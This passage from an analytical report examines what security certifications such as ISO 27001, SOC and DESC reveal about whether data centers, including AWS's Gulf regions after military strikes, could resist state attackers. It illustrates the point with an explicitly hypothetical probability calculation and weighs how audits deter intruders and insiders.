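AWS held many certificates at the time. The ISO 27001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint reissued in November 2023 lists both the Bahrain and UAE Regions. It expired in October 2025, but AWS had presumably renewed it. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* (2026), updated on February 25, 2026, still listed the company as certified. It also lists ISO 22301, a standard for business continuity.

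On March 5, days after the strikes, AWS announced that it had completed the annual audit for a Dubai government certificate covering its UAE Region. The certificate is valid until January 22, 2027 (AWS News Feed, *AWS completes the 2026 annual Dubai Electronic Security Centre (DESC) certification audit*, 2026). The auditors had probably done their work before the war, but a customer who saw only the announcement could have thought they had just checked the Region and found it in good order.

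These certificates weren't false, since ISO 27001 lets a company decide how much risk to accept. Nobody can reasonably expect a commercial data center to shoot down drones. Chan notes that guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not to defend against missiles. EY CertifyPoint itself describes the certificate as "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of AWS under the standard.

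A customer could reasonably have inferred from the certificates that AWS had a process for assessing risks and planning recovery, but not that a building would survive an attack, that two zones would not fail together, or that AWS kept a copy of the data in another country. TeleGeography points out that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. A customer would have learned more about its exposure to the war by checking where its backups were than by reading every certificate.

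An audit could have prepared customers somewhat better. The auditor could have asked whether AWS's risk assessment considered war in the Gulf and the loss of several zones at once. If AWS had promised to survive such a loss, the auditor could have examined how it planned to. But the regimes don't require an operator to make that promise, and PE-23, which covers hazards in choosing a site, is another control that no FedRAMP class requires.

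The strikes also fell within the period of a SOC audit. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* gives the period as April 1, 2025, to March 31, 2026. Losing a building isn't necessarily an audit exception, because fire suppression could have worked as designed even though AWS then had to abandon the building. If the audit covered these Regions, though, the auditor had the chance to examine how recovery controls worked in a real disaster, which would be better evidence than a maintenance report or a planned exercise. A customer should check the full report for any mention of the disaster.

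### How much a certificate should change an estimate

A certificate is strong evidence of resistance only if resistant buildings are much more likely to hold one than other buildings are. The figures below illustrate this but are invented, because nobody has measured the true rates.

Suppose a customer believes that 10% of data centers could resist a certain kind of state attack. Of the resistant sites, 99% hold a particular certificate, and so do 95% of the others. In a group of 1,000 sites, 100 are resistant and 99 of those are certified. Another 900 are not resistant, and 855 of those are certified. The chance that a certified site is resistant is therefore

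99 / (99 + 855) = 99 / 954, or about 10.4%.

The certificate has raised the customer's estimate by less than half a percentage point. It does so little because almost every site has one.

Lacking a certificate would matter more than having one. Only one resistant site lacks it, compared with 45 non-resistant sites, so an uncertified site has a 1 in 46 chance of being resistant, or about 2%. A customer could sensibly reject uncertified data centers even though certification adds almost no confidence that a site is resistant.

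The result depends mostly on how many non-resistant sites can get the certificate:

| Share of non-resistant sites that hold the certificate | Chance that a certified site is resistant |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10.4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 20% | 35% |

The 95% figure is a guess, but there is good reason to expect a high number. Large customers often demand these certificates, which gives most serious operators an incentive to get them, and the audits don't test whether a building could withstand an intelligence service. The figure would be lower in a market where many operators are too careless to pass.

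Additional certificates add little evidence of resistance. If a site held four, each with the same rates and each providing independent evidence, the estimate would rise only to about 11.6%. In practice the evidence isn't independent, because the auditors look at many of the same doors, policies and logs. One realistic test could provide stronger evidence. If 80% of resistant sites and 10% of the others would pass it, a pass would raise the estimate from 10% to about 47%. A covert test might provide such evidence about resistance to entry by deception, but not to altered hardware or a missile attack.

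### The case for audits against states

The calculation shows only whether a certificate helps a customer distinguish resistant sites from the rest. Audits could still make many buildings harder for states to attack. If they improve nearly every operator's security a little, customers will be safer even though the certificate won't identify the best operators.

If a careless operator never cancels old badges, an intelligence service may not need to recruit a current employee, and if visitors can walk around without an escort, it may not need a convincing contractor. Audits give operators a reason to fix these problems, and fixing them forces the attacker to use methods that cost more, take longer or carry a higher risk of discovery. That may be enough to deter a state with many possible targets, but probably not one that badly needs something in that particular data center.

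Audits also require operators to keep records that can expose an insider. A recruited employee can enter a room without setting off an alarm, but the badge system still records the entry, and a camera may film it. Investigators who suspect a leak can use these records to work out who was in the room. An employee who knows this may refuse to cooperate with a foreign intelligence service.

The usefulness of access records depends on how long the operator keeps them. PCI DSS requires three months, but a patient attacker may go unnoticed for longer. Someone also has to review the records, because a log of authorized entries doesn't show which entry had a malicious purpose.

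A large operator may have defenses well beyond those its audits check. Encryption can make a stolen disk useless, although it gives less protection to a running server, which has to decrypt data to use it. Google also plans for insiders, and other operators may do the same without publicizing it. A certified building may therefore be able to resist a state, but a customer needs evidence of this other than the certificate, such as a confidential briefing on which attackers the operator plans for.

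RAND's work on compliance also supports the view that mandatory standards can improve security. A separate RAND report on AI companies draws on case studies from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to identify four elements of an effective regime: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The four data center regimes already have requirements and auditors, and their overseers have some power to punish bad audits. But verification can only establish that a building meets the requirements it is checked against, so a certificate can't indicate much about resistance to state attackers unless the requirements address them.
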